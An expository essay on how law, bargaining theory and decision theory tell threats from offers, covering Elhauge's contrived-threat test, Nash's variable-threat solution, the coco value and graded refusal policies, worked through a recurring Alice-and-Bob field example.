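Parties can also try to shift the default during a negotiation. An envoy may say he would be happy to settle but is not sure he can control his army when it arrives. He presents an attack as what will happen unless the other side helps him prevent it. In a dispute over a pay cut, the union can argue that the default is the company's long-standing pay, while management can argue that the default is a profitable company. Armstrong concluded that agreeing on a default matters more than finding exactly the right one,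 since people can adjust their plans once they know it. But this gives each side a reason to establish a favourable default before the negotiation begins.

### Elhauge's contrived threats

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, looked for a test that would let courts judge threats of lawful action without deciding what morality requires. If the threatened act is illegal, as in a robbery, a court can condemn the threat for that reason alone. But courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreements that a party obtained by threatening something lawful, and legal scholars had struggled to explain when and why.

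In his definition, a threat is *contrived* if the threatened act would not have occurred had no threat been possible. If the act would have occurred anyway, the speaker is giving an uncontrived warning. The wording doesn't matter, and the speaker's purpose matters only as evidence of what the speaker would have done.

Elhauge defended the test by comparing how the parties rank three outcomes: they keep their contract, they modify it as the threatener demands, or the threatener carries out the threat. The recipient prefers the contract to the modification and the modification to the threatened act. The threatener prefers the modification to both of the others, or it would not have asked for it. The threatener is giving a warning if it prefers the threatened act to the contract, and making a contrived threat if it prefers the contract.

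If courts refuse to enforce contract modifications obtained by warnings, the party that gave the warning does what it warned of, and both parties end up worse off than with the modification. If courts refuse to enforce modifications obtained by contrived threats, a party gains nothing by making one, and the parties keep the original contract. The recipient is then better off. Elhauge argued that this rule also benefits the would-be threatener before signing, because the other party would otherwise offer worse terms and invest less in the relationship.

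A contrived threat can produce a change that raises the joint total, but he argued that the threat is unnecessary in such cases. If a change is worth 5 to one party and costs the other 3, the first can pay the second 4, leaving both better off. A contrived threat may also fail, and then either the threatener carries it out at a loss to both or they have quarrelled without gaining anything.

### Duress in the courts

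The American case *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902) shows how the test works. Fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each, plus two cents per salmon. After arriving, they said they would stop work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company had invested $150,000 in a cannery and could not replace them before the short season ended, so it agreed. The court later refused to enforce the increase. On the court's findings, the fishermen had no valid reason to leave, and leaving would have cost them their wages and their fare home. Elhauge concluded that they would have kept fishing if they had been unable to make the threat.

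He then changed the example so that another firm in Alaska had offered the fishermen $90 and the company had no practical way to make them pay damages for leaving. They would have left for the better pay, so telling the company that they would leave would have been a warning. Without the modification, they would have earned $90 instead of $100, and the company would have lost its crew. The company would have expected them to honour the contract in either version, so both demands would be threats if the default depended on the target's expectations.

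Courts cannot observe what would have happened without the threat, so they have to infer it. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a supplier threatened to stop delivering radar parts unless the buyer gave it all the parts orders under a second contract and paid more under the first. The supplier claimed that rising costs had made the parts unprofitable. Elhauge found this implausible, because rising costs don't explain why a supplier would want to sell more parts, or why it would demand extra money for parts it had already delivered.

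Sometimes the threatened act might have happened anyway. In *Wolf v. Marlton* (1959), a couple had agreed to buy a house from a developer, then decided to divorce and wanted their deposit back. They threatened to complete the purchase and resell to a buyer chosen to drive down the value of the developer's neighbouring land. They might have sold to such a buyer anyway, but they threatened to make it certain. Elhauge treated a threat as contrived if it overstates the likelihood of the act. If two bidders were equally likely to win and the couple had accurately reported this, they would only have been giving a warning.

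Elhauge applied the same reasoning to the United States Supreme Court's 2012 decision on Medicaid, a health programme that the federal government funds jointly with the states. Congress wanted the states to expand the programme and threatened to withdraw existing funding from any that refused. The Court struck down this threat. Elhauge argued that the threat was contrived because Congress preferred the existing programme to having none. The Court let Congress withhold the new money from states that refused the expansion. Congress would not have paid that money except to get the expansion.

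### Why a credible threat can still be contrived

Some scholars would enforce any contract modification obtained by a credible threat, because the threatener will carry out such a threat if the target ignores it. Elhauge objected that a threat may be credible only because someone has made it. A supplier who would lose money by abandoning a contract can withhold deliveries one day at a time, expecting the buyer to give in before the losses become serious. A threatener may also carry out a threat to protect a reputation or out of anger. If the value of that reputation depends on courts enforcing the agreements it produces, the credibility test is circular, because the threat's credibility depends on the enforcement decision that the test is meant to settle.

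Bob's deposit with the neighbour, which turned his threat into a warning under Schelling's definition, is another example. Elhauge asks what would have happened if Bob could not have made demands. Bob would have had no reason to leave the deposit, so Wreck is still contrived.

Anger is harder to classify. If the Alaskan fishermen had been angry enough to leave no matter what they lost, their statement would have been a warning by Elhauge's definition. But people can fake anger or work themselves into it to sound convincing. He thought courts were right to ask for an objective reason, even though they would sometimes misclassify a sincere warning.

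He also rejected Nozick's moral baseline because, where it gives a different answer from a prediction, it condemns a proposal even though the harm would have happened anyway, and silencing the speaker would only make the harm certain. In his view, the law should instead increase the penalty for the harmful conduct itself. The predictive test classifies the proposal of the slave owner who beats his slave every morning as a warning. This may be a reasonable answer to whether the slave gains from hearing the proposal, but it does not imply that the owner has treated the slave acceptably or that their bargain is fair.

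### New bargains and blackmail

A contract gives the test a clear starting point because the parties have already agreed on what they will do, but new agreements often lack one. For these, Elhauge used the market price where one exists. A seller who can get that price from someone else would refuse to sell for less, so saying so is a warning even if the buyer is desperate. In *Batsakis v. Demotsis* (1949), a Texas court enforced a promise to pay $2,000 for a loan worth about $25 that the lender had made in wartime Greece. Nobody had shown that the terms differed from the going rate, and the lender would probably not have lent on terms better for the borrower. A doctor who refuses to save Bill Gates's life for less than $1 billion, however, is making a contrived threat, since she would otherwise have treated him at her usual rate.

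The market price is still the baseline if the proposer has cut the target off from the market. In Elhauge's example, a seller misleads a buyer into giving up other options and then demands more than the market price. Without the prospect of making that demand, the seller would have sold at the market price and would not have misled the buyer, so the threat not to sell is contrived. According to Kiener, the philosopher David Zimmerman similarly thought that a badly paid job offer could be coercive if the employer was actively preventing the worker from finding a job elsewhere.

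Elhauge divided blackmail into two kinds, according to what would have happened without the demand for payment. If revealing a secret would bring the blackmailer no significant benefit, the threat is probably contrived, because few people would take the trouble to collect and document secrets for nothing. The victim then pays for silence he would otherwise have had for free. But an investigative reporter who would have published the story anyway is giving a warning, and both the reporter and the subject may prefer payment to publication. Their agreement harms the people who would have learned something from the story. If the story concerns a crime, those people's interest outweighs that of the two parties, so the law has good reason to refuse to enforce the agreement. Elhauge thought the answer was less clear for merely embarrassing information.

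This test helps with Armstrong's photographer example, although it doesn't settle every version. A photographer who would have published the background shot anyway is giving the couple a warning. One who went looking for couples to charge is making a contrived threat, since he would not otherwise have taken the picture. The version in which unprofitable photographers change jobs is harder. Such a photographer might well publish a picture he already has, but if no photographer could ever charge couples for silence, he might not have been there to take it. To apply the test, we therefore have to decide how much of the past to change.

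### A similar definition in decision theory

Some people who write about decision theory online define a threat in nearly the same way, mostly because they want a policy for deciding which demands to refuse. They call a proposal a threat only if carrying it out would leave its maker worse off than never having made it. By this definition, a lender who says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage is not making a threat, because repossession is in the lender's interest anyway. An owner who mistook this warning for a threat and ignored it as a matter of policy would lose the house.

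The definition uses the same comparison as Elhauge's ranking of the threatened act and the contract. It adds that an act does not count as the actor's best choice if the actor, or someone who created the actor, shaped the actor's preferences to influence the target. Without this addition, Bob could escape the definition by training himself to enjoy fouling fields, or by hiring an agent who already enjoys it. Elhauge's rule against contrived efforts to make a threat credible serves the same purpose.

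Under both definitions, demanding payment to stop something one would do anyway is not a threat. Not all philosophers agree. *Notes to Coercion* mentions a case from Michael Gorr in which Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching television, and Smith proposes to change the habit for a fee. Gorr was willing to call this coercive. But Smith would watch television even without the proposal, and refusing it leaves Jones no worse off, so a test based on either comparison would not count it as coercive.

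### What the threat of Wreck costs Alice

Bob's proposal to Wreck the field fails both tests. If Alice refuses and he keeps his word, she gets -10, which is worse than any plausible default. Wreck is also contrived, because Bob gets -1 from it and would otherwise Build for 4. The online definition gives the same result, since carrying out the threat leaves him 5 worse off than Building.

Whether Alice is worse off if she settles depends on the default. Suppose she pays 7 and Bob Shares, which leaves her with 1 and him with 9. If the default is Build without a deal, she would have had 0, so she has gained 1. If the default is the plain bargain at a price of 5, she would have had 3, so the threat has left her 2 worse off.

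The two defaults come from removing different things from the story. If we remove every proposal, Bob Builds and Alice gets 0. If we remove only the possibility of Wreck, they can still trade, and under the rule of equal gains she gets 3. The second comparison seems better for measuring the threat's effect on her, since she could have paid for Share without it. But it assumes that they would have reached a deal and that the price would have been 5.

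Whether the settlement counts as extortion under Armstrong's conditions also depends on the default. If the default is 0, surrendering leaves Alice better off, with a payoff of 1, so Bob's demand for 7 is not extortion. If the default is the plain bargain, every condition for extortion holds, because Alice's surrender would gain Bob 2 and lose her 2, and Wreck would be worse than the default for both.

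However, using the plain bargain as the default can make ordinary haggling count as extortion. Suppose that Wreck is impossible and Bob says, "Pay 7 and I will Share, or I will Build," although he would accept 5 if Alice held out. If she gives in, she again gets 1 instead of 3, and Bob gets 9 instead of 7. If Bob carries out the threat, she gets 0 and he gets 4, which is worse for both than the plain bargain, so he would rather back down and take 5. The demand therefore meets all of Armstrong's conditions for extortion, even though Bob is only haggling over something that is his to sell.

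Elhauge acknowledged that his test doesn't help with this kind of haggling. Bob would Share for anything above 2 if he could not insist on more, and Alice would pay anything below 8 if she could not insist on less. So at any price between 2 and 8, each has made a contrived threat to refuse a deal that would have benefited both. He concluded that neither party should be able to cancel the agreement on this ground, since both would be worse off if courts did not enforce such bargains.

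An existing contract would change the answer. If Alice and Bob had already signed at 5, Bob would get 7 by keeping the contract and 4 by Building, assuming that Alice had not yet paid and could not collect damages. A demand for 2 more would then be contrived, like the fishermen's demand for another $50. Before they sign, the test can be used to show that Wreck is contrived, but not to determine what Alice should pay for Share.

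## Nash's variable threats: harm as bargaining strength

Nash's bargaining theory gives a price for Share whether or not Bob can Wreck the field, and it does not require deciding which of Bob's acts are threats. In 1950 Nash took the disagreement point as given, and in 1953 he let the players choose it.

### The 1950 solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could gain by cooperating, and assumed that neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. If they fail to agree, each keeps what he has. Nash set both payoffs from disagreement to zero and looked for a rule that would select one of the available agreements.

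Nash wanted the rule to meet four conditions. The players should not settle on an agreement if another would make them both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. If they would choose an agreement from a large set, they should still choose it after some of the alternatives are removed. The choice should not depend on the units used to express either player's payoffs.

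The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains. To prove this, suppose the payoffs are rescaled so that the agreement with the largest product gives each player 1. No available agreement can then have a total above 2, because a lottery between that agreement and (1, 1) could have a product above 1. The set can now be enlarged with imaginary agreements until it is symmetrical, still with no total above 2. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from this larger set, and by the third condition, removing the imaginary agreements must leave that choice unchanged.

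In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, can barter their belongings but have no money. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and the product of their gains, 60, is larger than for any other trade. If they also had money that both valued equally, Bill would keep the ball, which is worth more to him than to Jack. Their total gain would rise to 18, and payments would give each of them 9.

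Nash's 1950 theory assumes that if Bill and Jack fail to agree, they go home with their own things, so Bill cannot threaten to break Jack's knife. The plain bargain over the field, with 3 for Alice and 7 for Bob, applies the same solution with Build as the disagreement point. Once Bob can Wreck the field, he can hurt Alice without her consent, and the theory no longer covers the case.

### The 1953 game

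Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to such cases with a model of negotiation in four steps:

1. Each player chooses a threat, which is what it will do if they fail to agree, and binds itself to carry it out.
2. The players learn each other's threats.
3. Each player separately names a demand, which is the payoff it insists on.
4. If some agreement can meet both demands, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise both carry out their threats.

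Only the first and third steps involve choices, so Nash called this a game with two moves. Bob's possible threats are Build, Share and Wreck. Alice can only threaten to limit what she pays him if the talks fail, and her best threat is to pay nothing.

Nash needed the threats to be binding because a player usually would not want to carry one out for its own sake. This is Schelling's problem of credibility, and Nash dealt with it by assuming that something would hold the players to their threats, just as he assumed that something would enforce their agreements. If nothing bound Bob to Wreck, he and Alice would be left with the plain bargain.

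The order of moves also matters. If Bob could commit first to both a price and a threat, he could charge Alice almost 18 for Share. In Nash's game, both players choose their threats at the same time, and Bob's threat only determines where they end up if their demands clash, so he still has to bargain over the price.

### From demands to equal gains

Suppose Bob has threatened Wreck and Alice has threatened to pay nothing. If they fail to agree, she gets -10 and he gets -1. Any two demands that total 10 or less are compatible, because Sharing produces 10 and Alice can pay Bob any part of it.

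If Alice demands 8 and Bob demands 2, neither has a reason to change, because asking for more would set off the threats and asking for less would give money away. The same is true if Alice demands -5 and Bob demands 15. Every division of the 10 that leaves both players better off than they would be if the threats were carried out is an equilibrium, so the game seems to predict almost nothing about how they will divide the money.

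Nash solved this problem by *smoothing* the game. He made the players slightly unsure how much there is to divide, so that demands adding up to a little more than 10 may still succeed, with a probability that falls quickly as the total rises. Suppose Alice demands 8 and Bob demands 2. If either asks for slightly more, the risk of failure rises by the same amount, but failure would lose Alice 18 (from 8 to -10) and Bob only 3 (from 2 to -1). Bob therefore has more reason to take the risk, so he raises his demand and she lowers hers until both have the same amount to lose, 10.5. When Nash let the uncertainty shrink towards zero, the equilibrium approached the division with equal gains, which gives 0.5 to Alice and 9.5 to Bob.

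Luce and Raiffa called this argument ingenious and mathematically sound, but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Several later theorists disagreed and supplied rigorous versions. In *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, Duman and Trockel (2020) checked whether smoothing could pick out any other division, which they said nobody had tried before. They found that, if lopsided in the right way, it could pick out every efficient division in which both players gain. One version would give Alice a third of the combined gain of 21 and Bob two thirds, leaving her with -3 and him with 13.

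Their result shows that the equal division comes from treating the players symmetrically. The lopsided versions reduce the two players' payoffs by different factors when their demands are too high. If the factor is the probability that both demands can be met, it must be the same for both players unless they disagree about that probability. So Nash's version is the natural one for two people with the same information. It doesn't show that two real bargainers would divide the gains equally if one were more patient or better informed.

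Nash also derived the solution from axioms. He kept his 1950 conditions for any fixed pair of threats and added two about the choice of threats. The first is that losing a possible threat can never make a player better off. If Bob lost the ability to Wreck, for example, his payoff would fall from 9.5 to 7. The second is that there is some way to restrict each player to a single threat without making the first player better off. Together, the axioms give each player what its best threat secures against the other's best threat.

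### The formula with payments

When the players can pay each other, the whole calculation reduces to one line. Write *s* for the largest joint total, and suppose the threats would leave Alice with *a* and Bob with *b*. An agreement gains them *s* − *a* − *b* between them, and Bob gets half of this on top of *b*:

Bob's payoff = *b* + ½(*s* − *a* − *b*) = ½*s* + ½(*b* − *a*)

Alice gets ½*s* − ½(*b* − *a*). Since neither player can change *s*, Bob wants *b* − *a* to be as large as possible and Alice wants it to be as small as possible. Their choice of threats is therefore a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. John von Neumann's minmax theorem shows that every finite zero-sum game has a value, an amount that one player can guarantee and the other can keep them from exceeding. Bob gets ½*s* plus half this value, and Alice gets ½*s* minus half of it.

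Here is what each of Bob's possible threats would earn him, with two variations on Wreck:

| Bob's threat | If he carries it out (Alice, Bob) | Bob's payoff minus Alice's | Settlement (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 8, 2 | -6 | 8, 2 |
| Build | 0, 4 | 4 | 3, 7 |
| Wreck | -10, -1 | 9 | 0.5, 9.5 |
| Wreck, if it costs Alice 30 | -30, -1 | 29 | -9.5, 19.5 |
| Wreck, if it leaves Bob at -50 | -10, -50 | -40 | 25, -15 |

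In the original example, Bob's best threat is Wreck. Alice pays him 7.5 for Share, compared with 5 in the plain bargain. If she would lose 30 instead of 10 from a fouled field, she pays 17.5, and the settlement leaves her much worse off than if he had never approached her. She still accepts, because refusing would leave her with -30.

The last row shows a threat that Bob would not make. His payoff rises by half a unit for each extra unit of harm his threat would do to Alice, and falls by half a unit for each extra unit it would do to him. Compared with Build, Wreck lowers Alice's payoff by 10 and Bob's by 5, so threatening it gains him half the difference, or 2.5. If Wreck left him with less than -6, he would do better to threaten to Build. Luce and Raiffa's view that a threat should hurt its target more than its maker is therefore correct for Nash's game, although Schelling was right to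 reject it for his own. Schelling's threatener states his terms and waits, whereas Nash's still has to bargain, and will concede more the more he stands to lose if bargaining fails.

### The case for doing without the distinction

To use the formula, we need to know what the players can do, what each outcome is worth to them and whether they can bind themselves. We don't need a default, such as what Bob would have done if he had said nothing or what Alice has a right to expect. Nash treated the players' possible actions as "abstract objects without special qualities", so for him Build and Wreck are two fallbacks with different payoffs.

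Armstrong's photographer case depended on a default that nobody could agree on. Suppose publication would cost the couple 1,000. If a magazine would pay the photographer 100 for the picture, he would publish it anyway, and Elhauge would call his proposal a warning. Under the formula, the couple pay 550. If no magazine wants the picture and publishing brings him nothing, Elhauge would call the proposal a contrived threat, and the couple pay 500. The two cases fall on opposite sides of the legal line, but the magazine's 100 changes the price by only a tenth, so the label is little help in predicting the payment.

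Bribery is an even purer case. In *Cooperative strategic games* (2021), Kohlberg and Neyman considered an official who can approve or reject a building project and gains nothing directly from either decision. We could describe the bribe as payment for a favour or as ransom to avoid a refusal, but the official can expect half the project's value either way.

The same analysis applies to ordinary competition. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price that starts at 10 and falls by 1 for each unit that reaches the market. The first firm's costs are 2 per unit and the second's are 4. Alone in the market, the first could make a profit of 16 and the second a profit of 9. If they collude, the first should do all the producing and pay the second to stay out. Each firm's best threat is to produce its monopoly output. If both did so, the first would make 4 and the second would lose 3. Under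 Kohlberg and Neyman's formula, the first therefore keeps 11.5 and pays the second 4.5. It is hard to say whether a firm that promises to produce its monopoly output is threatening its rival or just competing, but the payment can be calculated without deciding which.

Several theorists arrived at the same numbers by different routes. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that Nash, Raiffa, Selten, and Kalai and Rosenthal proposed solutions that all coincide for two players who know the game and can pay each other. They call this common solution the *cooperative-competitive value*, or *coco value*, because any two-player game splits into two parts:

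- In the team part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing.
- In the competitive part, each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

The coco value adds the best result of the team part to the value of the competitive part. In the field example, Share is best for the team and gives each player 5. Wreck is Bob's best move in the competitive part, where he wins 4.5 from Alice, so the totals are again 0.5 for Alice and 9.5 for Bob. In Kalai and Kalai's hot-dog example, each vendor gets $340 from the team part, and the competitive part transfers $100 from the second vendor to the first, for totals of $440 and $240. The first vendor's winning move in the competitive part is to go to the beach, as it would have done anyway, but the calculation is the same as when Bob's winning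 move is to wreck the field.

Kalai and Kalai also extended the value to players with private information about the state of the world, provided everyone can observe the true state after the game. They excluded information that stays private permanently, such as how much someone enjoys owning a painting.

### More than two players

With three or more players, any group may join together against the rest, so a theory of threats has to measure each group's strength. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern measured it by the total payoff the group could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley used these totals to define what is now called a player's Shapley value, an average of what the player adds to the groups it might join.

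Shapley himself saw a problem with the totals, which treat a threat that hurts only its target the same as one that hurts both sides. In the field example, Shapley's original method combines the two maximin payoffs, 4 for Bob and -10 for Alice, and gives him 12 and her -2. The result would be the same even if Wreck left him at -50, because the method in effect credits him with the income from Building and the threat of Wrecking, although he can't do both.

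The economist John Harsanyi proposed a remedy in 1963. Following Nash, he measured a group's strength by the largest margin by which it can guarantee to beat everyone else's combined payoff. If a group hurts the others at a loss to itself, that loss is subtracted from the harm it does. In Roger Myerson's *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* (1978), every set of players chooses a joint threat, and a rule turns all these threats into a final settlement. For games with payments, Myerson showed that two axioms leave only one such rule, which is closely related to the Shapley value.

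These many-player schemes were complicated, but Kohlberg and Neyman found a simpler formula. A player's value is the average strength of the groups that include that player, averaged first over groups of each size and then over the sizes.

Suppose Alice has a neighbour, Carol, with the same payoffs from the field. Bob alone can beat Alice and Carol's combined payoff by 19 if he Wrecks. Bob and one neighbour can beat the other by at most 4, by Building, because Wreck would also hurt Bob's partner. All three together get 18 by Sharing. Bob's value is the average of 19, 4 and 18, which is about 13.7. Without Wreck, Bob alone could beat the other two by only 4, and his value would be about 8.7. The threat therefore gains him 5, half from Alice and half from Carol.

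The formula rests on five axioms. Four resemble Shapley's: the players share the largest possible total, interchangeable players get the same amount, a player who gets nothing and affects nobody has a value of zero, and values add up across unrelated games. The new axiom, *balanced threats*, requires that everyone get zero if no group can beat the rest and the total available is zero. A key step in the proof uses *games of threats*, in which a group's strength is exactly minus the strength of everyone outside it. Kohlberg and Neyman had already found a unique value for these games in *Games of threats*. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) applies the same idea to games that move through a series of states.

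In the many-player theory's bribery examples, an official who may approve only one of nine equally valuable projects gets nine tenths of that project's value, because another applicant can always replace one who refuses to pay. A regulator who must approve or reject a large number of projects together gets only about a quarter of their total value. Two regulators who must both agree get about 42 per cent between them. If either one's approval is enough, competition cuts their combined share to about a twelfth.

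### What binds the threats

All these results depend on threats that players may not want to carry out. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, the first player would get 1 and the second 5 if both did what was best for themselves. The first player can also reduce both payoffs to zero. An analysis based on subgame perfection ignores this option because the first player would lose 1 by using it. In the Nash solution, the two players split the available total of 6 equally. Kohlberg and Neyman defend this by saying that people in a cooperative process cannot ignore such a threat. If the first player could lose 1 more by carrying it out, the settlement becomes 2.5 and 3.5. The formula therefore gives the first player less when the threat carries a larger loss, but it does not account for whether anyone would believe the threat.

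Kalai and Kalai quote Harsanyi and Selten's distinction between *variable threats* and *fixed threats*. Threats are variable if the players can commit themselves to retaliate, and fixed if the situation itself determines what happens without an agreement. Whether Alice should expect 0.5 or 3 therefore depends on whether Bob can in fact commit himself to retaliate.

Abreu and Pearce (2015) offer another answer, based on repeated dealings, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*. They first develop a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue for choosing among the equilibria of his game. They then apply similar reasoning to a game that continues indefinitely, in which the players can sign a contract at any time. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this setting. A threat can be what a player does while waiting for the other to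 agree. For instance, Bob could foul the field each season until Alice signs. He would need a reason to bear one more season's loss, but he would not need a binding promise to ruin the field for good. This makes Nash's assumption more plausible for neighbours and rival states than for strangers who meet once.

In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics don't have the parties choose threats. They start from how the parties would resolve an open conflict, and the expected result determines the agreement. Strength therefore still affects the settlement without any threat being declared in advance.

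### Threats as limits on a deal

In Nash's theory, any change in the disagreement point changes the settlement, even if both players would much rather settle than fight. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, keep this rule for individuals' disagreement payoffs but not for the threats of groups. A group's threat to walk away affects the settlement only if the group could do better by leaving.

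Suppose three people are dividing 12 and each would get nothing alone. They settle on 4 each. If two of them could leave and make 6 together, Vohra and Ray's solution would stay the same, because those two already get 8. If they could make 10, the settlement would have to give them that much, so it would become 5, 5 and 2. By contrast, if one person's disagreement payoff rose from 0 to 3, that person would get 6 and the others 3 each, even though nobody would have wanted to leave a deal that gave everyone 4.

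Vohra and Ray derive this treatment from axioms and use it to question the common view that it is fair to split the difference, giving each party what it could get alone plus an equal share of the rest. In games with payments, their solution instead favors final payoffs as close to equal as the groups' threats to leave allow. They credit Binmore, Shaked and Sutton with arguing in 1989 that individual outside options should be treated the same way, because a threat to leave is credible only if the party would get more by leaving than by staying.

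If we applied that idea to Bob, Wreck would be worthless to him, because it gives him -1 and he would never leave a deal worth 7 to get it. But Vohra and Ray developed their theory mainly for groups that can earn something by breaking away, and a threat to Wreck works by lowering Alice's payoff. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) models this power separately, listing what each group can impose on outsiders alongside what it can obtain for itself.

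### The objection that harm pays

Under Nash's solution, Bob gains by becoming more dangerous. If a stronger poison would raise the harm Wreck does to Alice from 10 to 30, it would increase his payoff by 10, even though he would never use it. He would therefore be willing to pay 9 for it, which would leave him with 10.5 and Alice with -9.5 and reduce their combined payoff from 10 to 1. Alice would pay up to 10 to keep the stronger poison out of his hands. The settlement is efficient only if we leave out what they both spend before bargaining. States that arm before they negotiate face the same incentive.

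Defenders of the theory can reply that it describes what players gain from bargaining strength, not what they deserve. In their work on bribery, for example, Kohlberg and Neyman suggest using the value of an official's position to design penalties that deter bribes. If the estimate of that value left out the official's power to refuse, the penalties would be too small. Similarly, a theory that predicted 3 for Alice when Bob had bound himself to Wreck would mislead her.

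This reply works less well for the coco value. Kalai and Kalai say they are not trying to describe how people behave. They address much of their argument to an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair outcome, and they list fairness among the principles behind their axioms. An arbitrator who followed them would order Alice to pay 7.5 for Share, and 17.5 if Bob had bought the poison. They can still argue that arbitration is voluntary, and that Bob would not accept an arbitrator who offered him 7 if he could get 9.5 without one.

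Bob can get 9.5 only if his threat is binding. Nash assumed that the players' threats would be enforced as well as their agreements, but a court can enforce a contract to Share the field and refuse to enforce a commitment to Wreck it. If Bob has no other way to bind himself, the disagreement point goes back to Build and the settlement to 3 and 7. The court can't use Nash's formula to decide which commitments to refuse, because Build and Wreck enter the calculation in the same way.

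## Policies that make threats unprofitable

Even if courts will enforce Bob's commitment to Wreck the field, Alice can still try to make his threat unprofitable. Bob threatens her because he expects her to pay. If he expected her to refuse, he would bargain instead, because he gets 7 from the plain bargain and -1 from Wreck. Some decision theorists conclude that Alice should choose a policy for answering threats based on which threats it would invite, instead of deciding about each threat after she receives it.

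Once Bob has committed to Wreck if Alice refuses, paying 7.5 leaves her with 0.5 and refusing leaves her with -10. *Factors of extortion scenarios* expects agents that follow causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it will cause, to give in to a threat this credible. An *updateless* agent instead follows the policy that looked best before it learned about the threat. It might ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible, and Bob would then have no reason to produce that evidence.

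### Flat refusal

The simplest policy is never to pay. The United States, for example, stakes its reputation on a public policy of refusing terrorists' ransom demands. Refusal also protects Alice from other people's threats. If her neighbours hear that she paid Bob 7.5, some of them may threaten her too, so she can lose much more than 7.5 by paying.

Flat refusal requires Alice to recognise a threat, meaning an act that Bob would not otherwise choose, but she doesn't need to know exactly what Bob would gain or lose. The drawback is that she gets -10 if Bob threatens her anyway, perhaps because he hasn't heard of her policy or thinks she is bluffing.

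Never paying is better for Alice than always paying only if few people would threaten her regardless. Suppose that everyone in Bob's position would threaten an Alice who always pays, which leaves her with 0.5. If she never pays, a fraction *f* of them still threaten her and carry out the threat, which gives her −10, while the rest agree to the plain bargain, which gives her 3. Her average payoff is then 3(1 − *f*) − 10*f*, or 3 − 13*f*, which is more than 0.5 only if *f* is below about 19 per cent.

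### Graded refusal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and AI, proposed a rule under which the target loses less, in a work of fiction where children learn to divide sweets. The target accepts an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the demander gets less than a fair share on average.

The rule is easiest to see in the *ultimatum game*. A proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder considers an even split fair. If the proposer tries to keep $6, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 and would have done better to propose an even split.

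| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Rejecting every offer below 5 would give the proposer the same reason to be fair, but the responder would get nothing whenever the offer was unfair. Graded refusal is also less harsh on a proposer who honestly misjudges what is fair. The responder's probability of accepting should fall further below the stated probability as the demand grows, so that asking for more always lowers the proposer's expected payoff.

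Other rules also reward fairness but waste more. For example, a responder could accept each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. The proposer would still do best by offering half, but the responder would then reject half of all fair offers.

Yudkowsky's rule works less well if the proposer can try again. Suppose the proposer first demands 9, which the responder accepts 5/9 of the time, and offers an even split after a rejection. The proposer then expects 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9, or about 7.2. To prevent this, the responder has to treat a rejection as final, but may then miss a better offer that the proposer makes for a good reason, such as learning that the goods are worth more.

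The rule extends to any game in which the target can estimate the demander's payoffs. If the demander's fair payoff is *F*, and the demander gets *S* when the target yields and *L* when the target refuses, the target should yield with probability just under (*F* − *L*)/(*S* − *L*).

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a crash gives each driver -100, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets -1. If they tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would expect 2, which we can take as fair. If one driver commits to going straight, the other should swerve with a probability just under 102/105, or about 97 per cent. The committed driver then expects less than the 2 from the coin toss. The other expects about -4, compared with -1 from always swerving and -100 from never swerving.

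### What Alice should refuse

Alice can apply the same rule to Bob if she takes the plain bargain, 3 for her and 7 for him, as fair. When he demands 7.5 and threatens to Wreck, he gets 9.5 if she pays and -1 if she refuses. She should pay with probability just under 8/10.5, or about 0.76, which keeps his expected payoff from threatening just below 7. If he threatens her anyway and carries out the threat whenever she refuses, she expects about -2, compared with 0.5 from always paying and -10 from never paying. Under the same assumptions as before, if a fraction *f* of the people in Bob's position threaten her regardless, her average payoff is 3 − 5*f*, so graded refusal beats always paying as long as *f* is less than half.

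| Bob's proposal | Alice pays with probability just under | Alice expects about |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay 7 and I will Share, or I will Build." | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| "Pay 7 and I will Share, or I will Wreck." | 0.80 | -1.2 |
| "Pay 7.5 and I will Share, or I will Wreck." | 0.76 | -2.0 |
| "Pay 12 and I will Share, or I will Wreck." | 0.53 | -6.8 |

In the first two rows, Alice refuses Bob more often when he is haggling than when he demands the same price by threatening to Wreck the field. If she refuses, Bob loses 5 when he is haggling, because he falls from 9 to 4, but he loses 10 when he is threatening, so she can refuse the threat less often and still remove his profit. The rule treats both proposals as demands for more than 7, so Alice does not need to decide which of them is a threat.

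The choice of 7 as Bob's fair payoff depends on the distinction between threats and offers. If Alice instead took the settlement from Nash's 1953 theory as fair, Bob's fair payoff would be 9.5, and she would pay 7.5 every time. To resist Wreck, she needs a standard of fairness under which Bob's ability to carry it out does not raise his fair payoff. Graded refusal does not provide such a standard, although it is used in deriving the ROSE value, a bargaining solution meant to have this property.

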